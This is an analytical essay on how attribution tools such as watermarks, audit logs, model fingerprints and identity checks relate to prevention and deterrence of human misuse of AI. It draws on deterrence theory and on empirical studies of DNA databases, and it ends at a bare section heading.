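# Attribution, deterrence and prevention in AI safety

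## Stopping a harm or tracing it afterwards

Attribution, in AI safety, means establishing which AI model produced an output or took an action, which account requested it, who held the account and which organisation, if any, that person worked for. Watermarks, activity logs and model fingerprints mainly serve this purpose. They don't stop harm by themselves, but they leave evidence that somebody may use later. Other safeguards, such as training a chatbot to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, act before any harm occurs and don't depend on identifying anyone. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026), a survey of ways to protect data and models, calls attribution a "more reactive line of defense". Reactive tools can still reduce harm, but often only if people behave differently because they expect to be identified.

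Suppose that a week before an election, someone asks a commercial video generator for a fake video of a politician admitting to bribery. The provider (the company that runs the model and sells access to it) may have a filter that recognises the politician's name and rejects the request, so no video is made. The provider may also watermark its output by hiding in every video a statistical signal that a detector can recognise later. And it may keep an audit log of who asked for what and when.

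If the filter works, voters never see the video. If it fails and the video circulates, a journalist with access to the detector can establish that the video is synthetic, and the provider can look up the account used to make it. That may limit the damage if the correction reaches as many people as the video did. Whether tracing deters the next fake video depends on who opened the account. A local campaign worker who paid with their own credit card has good reason to fear being traced. Someone who paid with a stolen card, in a country whose police will not cooperate, has very little, even though the log entry is just as accurate.

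### Prevention, incapacitation and deterrence

Prevention makes a harmful act impossible, or makes it fail, whoever attempts it. The filter is an example, and so is ordinary computer security. *Untangling Attribution* (Clark and Landau, 2011), an essay on tracing attacks across the internet, describes defences that people set up before an attack, such as software patches and good operating practice, and points out that none of them requires knowing who the attacker is.

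Incapacitation removes an offender's means to act, for example by imprisoning a burglar or banning a user's account. The same measure often deters as well, so the two effects are easy to confuse, but criminologists distinguish them. The National Research Council's *The Growth of Incarceration in the United States* (2014) treats them as two separate ways imprisonment might reduce crime. A ban that deters nobody still incapacitates for as long as the banned user stays out. Incapacitation may prevent less harm if someone else takes the offender's place, which the Council on Criminal Justice's *Impact of Long Sentences on Public Safety* (2024) calls the "replacement effect". With AI accounts, a more immediate worry is displacement, where the same person returns under a new name or moves to another company's model.

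Deterrence leaves offenders able to act but gives them a reason not to. In 1959 the American political scientist Glenn Snyder, writing about nuclear strategy, divided it into two kinds. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed or too demanding to carry out. Deterrence by punishment discourages it by threatening a penalty afterwards. In a passage quoted in Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, Snyder contrasts deterrence, which acts on an enemy's "intentions", with defence, which reduces the enemy's "capability".

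A single filter can therefore both prevent and deter. It prevents when it blocks a request, and it deters by denial when people hear that it blocks nearly everything and stop trying. Anyone measuring results can count the blocked requests, but the requests that nobody made leave no record.

Only deterrence by punishment requires a culprit. Military writers have tended to regard it as weaker than deterrence by denial for a different reason, that the threat may not be believed. According to Mazarr (2018), in *Understanding Deterrence*, most classic studies consider denial more reliable because an aggressor can see the troops in its path but can always hope that the defender won't retaliate. Anonymity makes punishment harder still. Freedman (2021), in *Introduction—The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research*, observes that denial may still work in the "grey area" of proxies and cyber-operations,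 whereas punishment requires accurately identifying the guilty party and finding a suitable sanction. These arguments about states and armies apply only partly to chatbot users. A provider can suspend an account without risking nuclear war, but it still has to identify the culprit.

### The four levels of attribution

A cyberattack can have several correct answers to the question "Who did it?" *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, by the security scholar Herbert Lin, gives an invented example. Someone breaks into a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84 and doesn't know it is being used. The intruder is George, a Chinese citizen in Greece who belongs to a Russian crime group. The head of the group recently had dinner with a friend in Russian intelligence, who complained about the facility but never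 mentioned hacking. Lin distinguishes between the machine, the human intruder and the party ultimately responsible. Identifying one may give clues to the next, but won't necessarily reveal it.

For AI, four levels are useful: the model, the account, the person and the sponsor.

Attribution to a model establishes that a particular system, or a descendant of it, produced the output. A basic watermark supports only this kind of attribution. *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive* (Aremu, Zhang and Lukas, 2026) calls such a watermark "zero-bit", meaning that the detector can find only that the mark is present. If the provider gives every account its own secret key, or encodes an account number in the mark, the same detector can also identify the account. Knowing that a video has a watermark is therefore not enough to tell whether it can be traced to an account or only to a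 model.

Tracing a harm to an account relies on the provider's records, and the evidence is often split between the provider and the victim. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as browsing websites or sending messages. The victim sees only what the agent does, while the provider sees only the account and its requests to the model. The paper's example is a 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face found and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed something odd in one of its own evaluations. The source became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

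Tracing an account to a person is a further step, since accounts can be stolen, shared or opened under a false name. An FBI official told Clark and Landau that "you're not looking for a computer; you're looking for a person". Lin compares the problem to a car that has killed a pedestrian, where the number plate leads to the owner, who may not have been driving. Payment records, search warrants and informants help identify the person.

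The sponsor is the organisation the person acted for, often an employer, a gang or a government. Lin stresses that identifying the sponsor is partly a legal and political judgement. In George's case, one could argue for blaming Greece, China, the crime group or Russia, and forensic work on the computers would not settle the question.

Investigators do not always work through these levels in order, and they can identify a sponsor without being able to name a person. In 2013 the security company Mandiant attributed a long espionage campaign, with high confidence, to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. As Lin recounts, Mandiant had profiles of several of the hackers but could not establish their real names with any certainty.

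Different purposes also require different levels of attribution. Clark and Landau give the example of floods of traffic from hijacked computers. A defender can stop the flood with the addresses of only some of the machines, but an arrest requires identifying a person, and a diplomatic protest requires identifying a state. In the case of the fake video, a newspaper can warn its readers once it knows which model was used, and a provider can suspend the user once it knows which account was used, but a prosecutor needs more than the model or the account.

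### What has to happen before tracing deters

For an offender to hold back because of a tracing tool, five things have to be in place:

1. Someone notices the harm.
2. Someone identifies the source, at the level that the penalty requires.
3. The person responsible is within reach of whoever could impose the penalty.
4. A penalty follows.
5. The offender expects all of this before acting.

Noticing a harm is often difficult. Lin observes that nobody investigates an incident that leaves no clue, and that clues may surface only long afterwards. A fake video has to be public to be useful to its maker, but a competent fraudulent email written by a chatbot looks like any other email, and the victim has no particular reason to ask an AI company about it.

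People who cause harm can sometimes be identified and still be beyond the reach of the law. Merchants who advertise through spam have to identify themselves somehow to receive payment, so some attribution is possible. Clark and Landau argue that "jurisdictional distance or legal ambiguity" protects spammers. Their essay also describes the developer of the ILOVEYOU computer virus of 2000, a Filipino who faced no charges because the Philippines made such conduct a crime only three months after the virus came out.

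The probabilities of meeting these conditions multiply. If each of the first four held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, a penalty would follow about 41% of harmful acts. If each held in 50% of cases, a penalty would follow about 6%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a better watermark may change little, because it improves the odds of only one condition and penalties stay rare if any other is seldom met.

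The offender's expectation is different in kind because it concerns what people believe. Mazarr argues that steps to make an attack less worthwhile matter only through their effect on the perceptions of the state they are meant to deter. Similarly, in criminology, Roche, Pickett and colleagues (2022), in *On the Measurement of Subjective Apprehension Risk*, call the subjective likelihood of arrest the central construct of deterrence theory. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, concludes from reviews of the evidence that the certainty of apprehension deters more effectively than the severity of the punishment. A secret watermark in an AI tool may therefore help to convict someone, but it cannot have deterred them. People may also fear a tool that barely works. Similarly, Lin argues that deterring hackers is possible because an intruder can never be fully confident of staying hidden.

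Tracing can be useful even when it deters nobody. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a badly configured agent that overwhelms another company's server while checking prices. Its owner meant no harm, so there was no decision to influence. But once the provider has matched the agent to an account, it can warn the owner, slow the agent down or cut it off. The provider needs only the account to do this. Cutting off a malicious user in the same way incapacitates them until they find another way in.

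### The tools compared

Safety reports usually sort these tools by the stage at which developers apply them. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes training, deployment and monitoring after deployment, and compares the stages to slices of Swiss cheese, each covering holes in the others. The comparison fits watermarks less well than it fits tools that block harmful content. A watermark does not stop a video that has got past the refusal training and the filter. The video still carries the mark, and any benefit depends on what people do next. The table therefore sorts the tools by when they act, what they reveal and who learns it.

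| Tool | When it acts | What it reveals | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | After the output is in circulation | Which generator made the output; also the account, if each has its own key or code | Anyone with access to the detector |
| Provenance metadata (a signed record attached to a file) | After the output is in circulation | How someone made and edited the file | Anyone who inspects the file, while the record is still attached |
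| Model fingerprint (a telltale feature of a model's weights or behaviour) | After someone finds a suspect model | Which model it is or descends from | Whoever can test the model and has something to compare it with |
| Audit log | After the act, unless someone reads it live | Account, time, request and output | The provider, and authorities through legal process |
| Agent identifier | While the agent acts, and afterwards | Which agent it is and on whose authority it acts | Services that deal with the agent, and investigators |
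| Customer identity check | Before access | The person or company behind the account | The provider, and authorities through legal process |
| Refusal training | At the moment of the request | Nothing about the requester | Nobody |
| Input and output filters | At the request, or before the output reaches the user | That a request or output looked dangerous | The provider |
| Removal of dangerous training data | Before the model exists | Nothing about any user | Nobody |
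| Restricted access | Before use | Who applied and who got in | The provider |
| DNA order screening | Before a company makes or ships the DNA | That an order resembles a dangerous sequence, and who placed it | The DNA company, and any authority it alerts |

In DNA order screening, companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens. Unlike the other measures here, screening doesn't involve the model, but it is relevant because someone who has obtained dangerous biological advice from an AI may still need to buy the DNA.

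Watermarks and logs can both show whether a given model produced a given text, but they differ in who can check. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) starts from a complete ledger of everything a model has produced, against which any text could be checked. Making such a ledger public would raise privacy problems and require constant updating and sharing, so the paper aims for a watermark that gives essentially the same answers without it. Aremu and colleagues point out that a log stays with the provider, while a watermark goes wherever the output goes. An authority that receives the detector and the list of account keys for one investigation can therefore keep tracing the same accounts' later output unless someone withdraws them.

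### When a tool changes category

Some tools in the table can either stop a harm or trace it, depending on how people use them. An audit log that an investigator opens a month later is only for tracing. If software reads the same entries as they arrive and halts the session when a pattern looks dangerous, the log is part of a filter. Bengio and colleagues list logging alongside filtering, flagging and emergency overrides as things a developer can do on spotting risky behaviour. Similarly, a watermark becomes part of a filter when a video platform checks every upload for it and refuses or labels the videos that carry it.

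A customer identity check excludes people who cannot or will not prove who they are, and it records everyone else's name before they have done anything. Having a name makes it easier to trace an account to a person, which is otherwise slow and uncertain. How much easier depends on how hard it is to borrow or buy somebody else's identity.

It is sometimes better to trace an action than to block it. Clark and Landau give the example of medical records in an emergency room. Access controls that wrongly shut out a doctor could endanger the patient, so it may be best to let the doctor in, establish exactly who is asking and log the request. This makes sense because the hospital employs the doctors, can check its own log and can discipline anyone who pries, and the doctors know this. An AI company is in a fairly similar position if its customer is a business with named employees. Logging is a much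 poorer substitute for blocking if the company serves anonymous users around the world.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, make many of the measures in the table ineffective. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer has no provider, so they face no identity checks, logs or filters except those they choose to install. They can also retrain the model to weaken its refusals. Material the developer removed from the training data is still missing unless someone trains the model on it again, a fingerprint may still show which model was used, and the DNA company can still check the order.

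## What models of deterrence predict

Whether someone commits a harmful act depends on how often a penalty follows such acts, how large it is, and how much they stand to gain. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an economics article first published in 1968, combines these factors by proposing that a person commits an offence if the benefit they expect from it, after accounting for the penalty's likelihood and size, exceeds what they could get by spending their time and money on something else. On this view, offenders have much the same basic motives as other people but differ in what they stand to gain and lose.

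Becker writes the expected benefit as

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, including any psychological reward, f is the punishment converted into money, p is the probability of conviction, and U is the satisfaction that a given sum brings. For someone indifferent to risk, the expression reduces to Y − pf. If the alternative is to gain nothing, that person holds back when the expected penalty, pf, is larger than the gain.

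### Expected penalties at home and abroad

For AI misuse, p can be split into the chances of detection, identification and reach, where reach includes actually imposing the penalty.

expected penalty = detection × identification × reach × penalty

Suppose a fraudster uses a chatbot to write convincing emails, expects to make $100,000, and would find the likely punishment as bad as losing $1,000,000. The probabilities below are invented.

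| Fraudster | Detection | Identification | Reach | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abroad | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.05 | $36,000 |
| Abroad, perfect identification | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.05 | $45,000 |
| Abroad, better reach | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | $144,000 |
| At home | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | $648,000 |
| At home, perfect identification | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | $810,000 |

Perfect identification does not deter the fraudster abroad, because $45,000 is still less than the gain. It would newly deter only people abroad who expected to make between $36,000 and $45,000. Raising reach to 0.2 does deter this fraudster, as would any reach above about 0.14.

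At home the fraud is already unprofitable. The chance of identification could fall from 80% to just over 12% before the fraud became worthwhile, so a better watermark adds little here too. Attribution tools make the most difference to people who are within reach but hard to identify. If the chance of identification at home were only 10%, the expected penalty would be $81,000 and the fraud would be profitable. Doubling that chance to 20% would raise the expected penalty to $162,000 and make the fraud unprofitable.

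An AI company can improve detection and identification by itself, but it has little control over reach. Writing about cyberattacks in general, the Stimson Center (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that companies can help with technical attribution, but only governments can impose legal and economic sanctions or retaliate diplomatically. It therefore considers deterrence mainly a matter of political resolve.

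In principle, a government could raise the penalty without extending its reach. The fraudster abroad would be deterred if the punishment were as bad as losing about $2.8 million. Becker shows that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few very severely, since police and courts cost money. But a penalty this severe works only if the offender has that much to lose.

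Prevention reduces the expected gain in the same calculation. If a filter makes 70% of attempts fail, the fraudster abroad can expect $30,000 from an attempt instead of $100,000. That is less than the original expected penalty of $36,000, so a mediocre filter and a weak threat together deter someone whom neither would deter alone. This assumes that a failed attempt carries the same risk of punishment as a successful one. If the provider ignores failed attempts and the fraudster can keep trying, repeated attempts restore most of the expected gain.

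### When there are several suspects

The formula above leaves out innocent people. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who faces several potential attackers and may punish the wrong one. At most one of them gets an opportunity to attack, and decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal, which represents all the available evidence, such as the location of the servers and the style of the malicious code. The signal may be a false alarm, miss a real attack, or point to the wrong party. The defender then decides whom to punish, if anyone.

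Each attacker knows its gain from attacking, measured on a scale where punishment is a loss of 1. It attacks if that gain exceeds the amount by which attacking raises its chance of punishment. If a country faces a 30% chance of retaliation when it attacks and 20% when it does nothing, only the 10-point difference deters it. Wrongful punishment therefore weakens deterrence, as well as being unfair.

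The defender gains y from punishing a suspect, guilty or not, and loses 1 if the suspect is innocent. It therefore punishes only when its confidence in the suspect's guilt is above 1 − y. If y is 0.25, it has to be more than 75% sure.

A defender's confidence about who attacked it depends partly on the evidence and partly on how often each suspect usually attacks. Suppose a clue fits two countries equally well. If they attack equally often, the defender should give each a 50% chance of being responsible. If the first country starts attacking four times as often as the second, the chance that the second is responsible falls to 20%. The second country can now attack with less fear of punishment, although the quality of the evidence hasn't changed. More attacks by one party therefore encourage attacks by the others. Baliga and colleagues connect this with the cyberattack on the opening ceremony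 of the 2018 Winter Olympics. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence carried it out through North Korean internet addresses, at a time when North Korea was already suspected of other attacks.

By the same reasoning, only some improvements in attribution strengthen deterrence. In the model, reducing false alarms always does. Detecting more attacks does too if the new detections are as easy to attribute as the old ones, or if they never lead the defender to punish the wrong party. Missing an attack can be better than detecting it and being unsure who did it, because each ambiguous case makes the defender more hesitant to punish in the others.

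Two kinds of improvement can backfire. The first is detecting more attacks whose source is hard to identify. In an invented example from Baliga and colleagues, Iran defends against possible attacks by Israel and Saudi Arabia. Iran misses a third of each country's attacks and receives one of two signals when it detects the rest. One signal usually comes from an Israeli attack but sometimes from a Saudi one, and the other comes only from Saudi attacks. Iran punishes after either signal, and Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities while Saudi Arabia attacks at 50%.

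Iran then improves its detection and catches every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. The second signal is no longer proof of Saudi guilt, so Iran stops punishing after it, and Saudi Arabia begins to attack at every opportunity. More of the attacks that look Israeli are now Saudi, so Iran's confidence in Israeli guilt after the first signal falls from about 76% to about 62%, below the 75% it needs to punish. Iran stops punishing after that signal too, and Israel and Saudi Arabia both attack whenever they can. A tool that detected many more AI-generated fakes without distinguishing between their sources might have a similar effect on whoever decides on penalties.

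The second kind is to look for certainty when the existing evidence already leads to punishment. In the paper's example, North Korea is the only possible attacker, and signals of an attack are sometimes false alarms. The United States then discovers a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use, though it can find the snippet in only a quarter of attacks. It always punishes when it finds the snippet. A signal without the snippet is now more likely to be a false alarm, so the United States punishes after only a third of such signals, where it used to punish after two-thirds of all signals. The chance that an attack is punished falls from 50% to about 42%, and North Korea attacks in 33% of cases instead of 25%.

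Watermarks could create the same difficulty. If investigators come to expect a watermark in everything a model produces, they may take a file without one as evidence that none of the provider's customers was responsible, even if one of them removed the watermark.

A defender can avoid some of these problems by committing to a policy in advance, and the best policy is harsher only in some cases. In another example, a defender who would otherwise punish half the time after either a weak or a strong clue does better by committing to ignore the weak clue and punish three-quarters of the time after the strong one. Adding a milder penalty can also weaken deterrence, because the defender may use it in doubtful cases that would otherwise have led to the full penalty. For example, an AI company that introduces formal warnings might start sending them to users it would previously have banned.

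The model assumes that punishment always hurts, that the defender would want to punish a culprit it was sure of, and that attackers know how good the defender's evidence is. If attackers don't know this, better evidence can only help the defender, since it makes punishment more accurate without changing anyone's behaviour.

### When several parties decide together

Sometimes no single party has the authority to punish. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) considers a hypothetical coalition of four states that jointly owns a deterrent, such as nuclear weapons, and votes on whether to use it. Choosing a voting rule means balancing the chance that the coalition fails to retaliate after a real attack against the chance that it retaliates when there was no attack or when someone else was responsible.

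In this model an attacker gains B if nobody retaliates and loses C if the coalition does. It attacks if the probability of retaliation is below B / (B + C). With the fraudster's figures the threshold is about 9%, compared with 10% in the earlier calculation, because here retaliation also deprives the attacker of B.

Aambø compared seven ways of weighting the votes under 14 sets of assumptions about how reliable the members are. Equal votes did best on average, scoring 0.93 on a standard measure of how well a rule separates real attacks from false ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Leaving the decision to one member did worst, scoring 0.72. With equal votes, the best threshold was usually two votes out of four, which Aambø calls majority rule, though it is only half. The coalition retaliated after 92% of real attacks and in 12% of the cases with no real attack, excluding one set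 of assumptions under which the members were almost guessing.

That threshold maximises the first rate minus the second, so it treats a percentage point of wrongful retaliation as no worse than a percentage point of missed attacks. This would be a poor rule for banning customers from AI services, because nearly all of them are innocent. Suppose four AI companies share a ban list and have a million customers in common, 100 of them malicious. Each company independently flags 85% of the malicious customers and 5% of the innocent ones, which are the most favourable figures in Aambø's set. Banning everyone flagged by at least two companies would remove about 99 malicious customers and 14,000 innocent ones. Requiring three flags would remove about 89 malicious customers and 480 innocent ones, and requiring all four would remove about 52 malicious customers and six innocent ones.

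These figures also depend on the companies making their mistakes independently. Aambø makes the same assumption about states and acknowledges that it is highly unlikely to hold, since allies share and discuss intelligence. If all four companies bought the same detection software, four flags might be little more evidence than one.

### Attackers with nothing to fear from blame

Some attackers would not suffer even if everyone knew who they were. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) describes a "blame game" in which an attacker chooses whether to attack and the victim then chooses whether to blame the attacker. The attacker may be invulnerable to blame, either because nobody can trace the attack conclusively or because the victim has no suitable way to respond. A "knowledgeable" victim knows whether the attacker is vulnerable, which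 takes political as well as technical understanding.

A vulnerable attacker gains G from the attack and loses l if the victim blames it. If the victim would not accuse it on a guess, the attacker attacks only when it believes the chance that the victim is knowledgeable is below G / l. With a gain of $100,000 and a loss of $1,000,000, a chance above 10% deters it, as in Becker's formula. An invulnerable attacker attacks whether or not the victim is knowledgeable.

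The victim also has something to lose. Blaming an invulnerable attacker has a cost, C, because the victim looks powerless or invites further retaliation. Blaming a vulnerable one brings a benefit, g, and doing nothing has a cost, n, in public criticism. A victim who doesn't know the attacker's type should blame it only if the probability that it is vulnerable exceeds

(C − n) / (g + C)

If C is 50, g is 30 and n is 10, the victim needs to be more than 50% sure. If public anger raises n, the cost of silence, to 30, it needs to be only more than 25% sure. A victim may stay silent even when it knows who the culprit is. Edwards and colleagues give the example of Syria, which did not accuse Israel after Israel destroyed a nuclear facility under construction there. They argue that Syria probably knew who was responsible but had no response that would hurt Israel. Public accusations are therefore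 an incomplete record of what victims have found out.

Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely benefits from improving its attribution alone, and does better to reduce what the attacker gains or increase what the attacker loses. In their model, stronger defences also fail to stop an invulnerable attacker, because attacking takes no money or effort. In practice, an attack may take months of skilled work, and good defences can make that work not worth doing.

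The political scientist Jon Lindsay was more optimistic about serious attacks. In *Tipping the Scales* (2015) he argued that attribution gets easier as the stakes rise, because the victim of a major attack is more willing to pay for a long investigation and the punishment that follows. The police will not spend $200,000 tracing a $2,000 fraud, but an intelligence agency may spend far more to find out who attacked a power grid. According to Edwards and colleagues' summary, Lindsay concluded that deterrence works for high-value targets, while denial and defence are a wiser investment for low-value ones.

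AI misuse complicates this in two ways. First, a fraudster may take $2,000 from each of a thousand people. The total is large, but no victim has much reason to investigate, and the AI provider, whose logs cover the whole campaign, may be the only party able to see its size. Second, AI may reduce the number of people needed for a serious attack. Large operations leave clues partly because they involve many people and purchases, and one person working with an AI system might leave fewer. Spending more on the investigation would then achieve less than Lindsay's argument suggests.

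### Harms too large to pay for

An offender who is easy to identify and sue may still have too little money to pay, in which case lawyers call the offender judgment-proof. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) treats inability to pay as one of four considerations in choosing between liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause, and regulation, which tells them in advance what precautions to take. The others are whether the regulator or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

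If a small company with assets of $10 million sells an AI product that has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, the expected damage is $10 million. A $1 million precaution that removed the risk would be worth taking. But the company can't lose more than its assets, so its own expected loss is 1% of $10 million, or $100,000. If there is also an even chance that nobody traces the harm to the company, its expected loss falls to $50,000. Perfect attribution would restore it to $100,000, still only a tenth of the cost of the precaution, and larger damages awards would not increase it further.

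This limits Becker's proposal to make up for a low probability of punishment with a severe penalty. The fraudster abroad would have needed to face a loss of $2.8 million, and few fraudsters have that much. Courts can imprison people who have no money, but in many countries a life sentence is about the most severe penalty they can impose. If someone used an AI system to help start a pandemic that killed millions of people, no penalty would be in proportion to the harm, and no payment could compensate the dead.

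In Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), neither liability nor regulation is sufficient on its own. The regulator lacks perfect information about the risk, and liability creates a weaker incentive when those who cause harm might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Using both is generally better. Shavell argues for important direct constraints on activities that seriously endanger health or the environment.

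AI developers often know more about their models than a regulator does, which favours liability over regulation. The largest developers can also pay for harms that would bankrupt a start-up, but even they could not pay for a catastrophe. Logs and fingerprints reduce a developer's chance of escaping a lawsuit, but they do not increase the amount it can pay. For catastrophic harms, Shavell's reasoning supports requiring precautions beforehand.

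### People whom no penalty deters

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a technology that makes mass destruction cheap and easy. Human motives vary so widely, he argues, that a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would use it even if it harmed them greatly. In terms of the blame game they are invulnerable, like a government with nothing to fear from sanctions, except that they may fully expect punishment and accept it.

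How much this matters depends on how many people have access. Suppose that one person in ten million would use such a technology whatever the penalty, and that access is unrelated to motive.

| People with access | Expected number undeterrable | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 10 | More than 99.99% |

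The rate of one in ten million is a guess, but the pattern does not depend on it. If such people are ten times rarer, the same chances apply to groups ten times larger. Restricting a dangerous capability to a thousand vetted researchers therefore makes it unlikely that any such person has access, which no penalty could achieve among 100 million anonymous users. The first row probably understates the risk, though, because someone who wants to cause mass harm has a strong reason to try to become one of the thousand.

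Deterrence can still reduce the number of attempts that prevention has to stop. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100 million users would attempt a serious harm if there were no penalty, and that no threat would deter ten of them. If the threat of punishment deters 90% of the other 990, 109 people would still make an attempt. Safeguards that block 99% of attempts would then let about one succeed, compared with ten without deterrence.

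Whether that is good enough depends on the harm. If each success is a fraud costing $100,000, deterrence has reduced the losses by almost nine-tenths, and the ten who ignore the threat hardly matter. If one success could kill millions of people, an average of one success is a disaster. To keep the chance of any success below 1%, safeguards would have to stop about 99.999% of attempts without deterrence and about 99.99% with it. Deterrence lets the safeguards fail nine times as often, but that standard is still extremely hard to meet.

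People described as undeterrable may be undeterred only by the threat of punishment. Someone willing to die for a cause generally still wants the attack to succeed, so deterrence by denial may work where punishment does not. They may also need a supplier or accomplice who has more to lose and may therefore be deterred by punishment.

### What would count against the models

The arguments rest on different assumptions, and different observations would contradict them.

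| Argument | Main assumption | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Becker | Offenders weigh the expected gain against the expected penalty | Offences stay level when the chance of conviction rises and offenders know it |
| Baliga and colleagues | Attackers know how good the evidence is, and the defender wants to punish only the guilty | One suspect attacks more often, the evidence stays ambiguous, and the other suspects do not follow |
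| Aambø | Members judge independently and vote as they judge | Members make the same mistakes, so extra votes do not reduce wrongful retaliation |
| Edwards and colleagues | Blame either hurts an attacker or does not, and attacking is free | Attackers with nothing to lose from blame hold back when attribution improves |
| Lindsay | Victims invest more in attribution as the stakes rise | Culprits escape identification as often after grave attacks as after minor ones |
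| Shavell | Companies take care in proportion to what they expect to pay | Companies with few assets take as much care as rich ones under the same liability rules |
| Bostrom | Some people would cause mass harm at any cost to themselves | Millions of people have easy access to such means for many years and nobody uses them |

Some of these arguments are hard to test because they can be made to fit results that seem to contradict them. Becker cites studies of seven kinds of serious crime in the United States in which the probability of punishment usually had a larger effect than its severity. Offenders who were indifferent to risk would respond equally to both, so he infers that offenders enjoy risk. He may be right, but the studies did not measure offenders' taste for risk separately. The blame game has a similar weakness if analysts call an attacker invulnerable only after it has ignored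 an accusation. A fair test would classify attackers beforehand, for instance by whether they live in a country that extradites suspects to the victim's country, and then compare how the two groups behave when identification improves.

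## What happened when offenders became easier to identify

Places that identify many offenders usually differ in other ways from places that identify few, including how severely they punish, so comparing them is a poor way to measure deterrence. Researchers have therefore looked for laws that suddenly made some offenders easier to identify, left penalties much as they were and did not affect otherwise similar people. DNA databases are the best example. Police can search a database of known offenders for a match to blood or skin cells found at a crime scene. Being in the database makes a person easier to catch if they reoffend, but doesn't lengthen their sentence.

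### DNA databases

American states began collecting DNA from some sex offenders in 1988 and gradually added people convicted of other crimes. Doleac (2017), in *The Effects of DNA Databases on Crime*, compared men released from prison in the year before one of these expansions with men released in the year after it. The sample covers expansions in seven states between 1994 and 2005. Doleac predicted each man's risk of reoffending from characteristics such as his age and criminal record, and the predicted risk was almost the same in both groups. But the men released later were much more likely to have to give a DNA sample.

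The requirement reduced the share of serious violent offenders with a new conviction within five years by 4.5 percentage points, or 17%. Among serious property offenders, the reduction was 2.4 points, or 6%. When Doleac controlled for the month of release, that second reduction shrank to 1.2 points, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

These figures count convictions. A database reduces convictions by deterring some crimes but increases them by helping to solve others, so the true deterrent effect should be larger than the fall in convictions. In an earlier version of the study, Doleac (2012) found that violent offenders in the database were more likely than similar offenders outside it to return to prison, and took this to mean that the extra arrests outweighed the deterrence. If returns to prison were treated as a measure of crime, the same result would suggest that the databases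 increased violent offenders' crime.

*The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders* (Anker, Doleac and Landersø, 2021) uses a Danish reform to separate deterrence from detection. Until May 2005, Denmark's database included only suspects in grave cases such as murder and rape, and only if their DNA was essential to the investigation. The reform let police add anyone charged with an offence carrying a maximum sentence of at least 18 months. Police were short-staffed over the summer and took until October to put the reform into practice, by which time the share of charged men added to the database had risen from 4% to almost 40%. Among 38,674 men aged 18 to 30, the study compares those charged in the two years before that summer with those charged in the two years after it, allowing for existing trends.

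Registration reduced the chance of a new conviction within a year by 6.5 percentage points, or 42%. Over three years the reduction was 4.7 points from a base of 37.5%, and it was only marginally significant. Anker and colleagues point out that the later estimates may be too low, because men who stayed out of the database at first often entered it after another charge.

The study isolated the effect of deterrence by using the delay in DNA testing. Danish police should expect to wait about four weeks for a DNA result, so a database match is very unlikely to have led to a charge made within three weeks of the crime. Any fall in convictions from these fast charges therefore has to come from deterrence. In the first year, the chance of such a conviction fell by 43%. Convictions from slower charges hardly changed. Deterrence should have reduced those too, which implies that the database was helping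 police solve more of the crimes that still took place.

The Danish figures also show how strongly crime responded to the chance of detection. Leaving out minor offences such as bicycle theft, police normally solved about 40% of crimes. Registration raised this by almost five percentage points, or about 12%, and registered men committed about 32% fewer crimes over three years. Dividing 32 by 12 gives about 2.7, so a 1% increase in the chance of detection reduced crime by about 2.7%. This ratio applies only to small changes, because doubling the chance of detection can't reduce crime by 270%. The calculation also assumes that registration deters quickly solved and slowly solved crimes equally. If the effects on the two kinds of crime differed by 20%, the ratio would be between about 2.4 and 2.9.

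Imprisonment does not explain the result. When Anker and colleagues adjusted for the time men spent in prison during the follow-up, the estimated reduction was slightly larger.

In both countries the men knew about the database, because somebody had taken their blood or saliva. Laboratories took a long time to analyse many of the American samples, and Doleac thinks it extremely unlikely that offenders knew about the backlogs. Some of the men may therefore have changed their behaviour because they thought they were already in the database when they were not. Similarly, if the Danish men overestimated what DNA evidence can do, they were responding to a bigger increase in their chance of being identified than the one that took place.

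Only the authorities can search a DNA database, so registration needn't affect how employers or neighbours treat an offender. In Denmark, the younger registered men spent more time in education and the older ones spent about four more months in work over the following four years. Public registers of sex offenders seem to work less well. Doleac cites three studies in which they did not reduce reoffending, possibly because the stigma makes it harder to return to normal life. An AI company that published the names of banned users, instead of keeping them in private records, might have the same problem.

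### Sweden's file sharers

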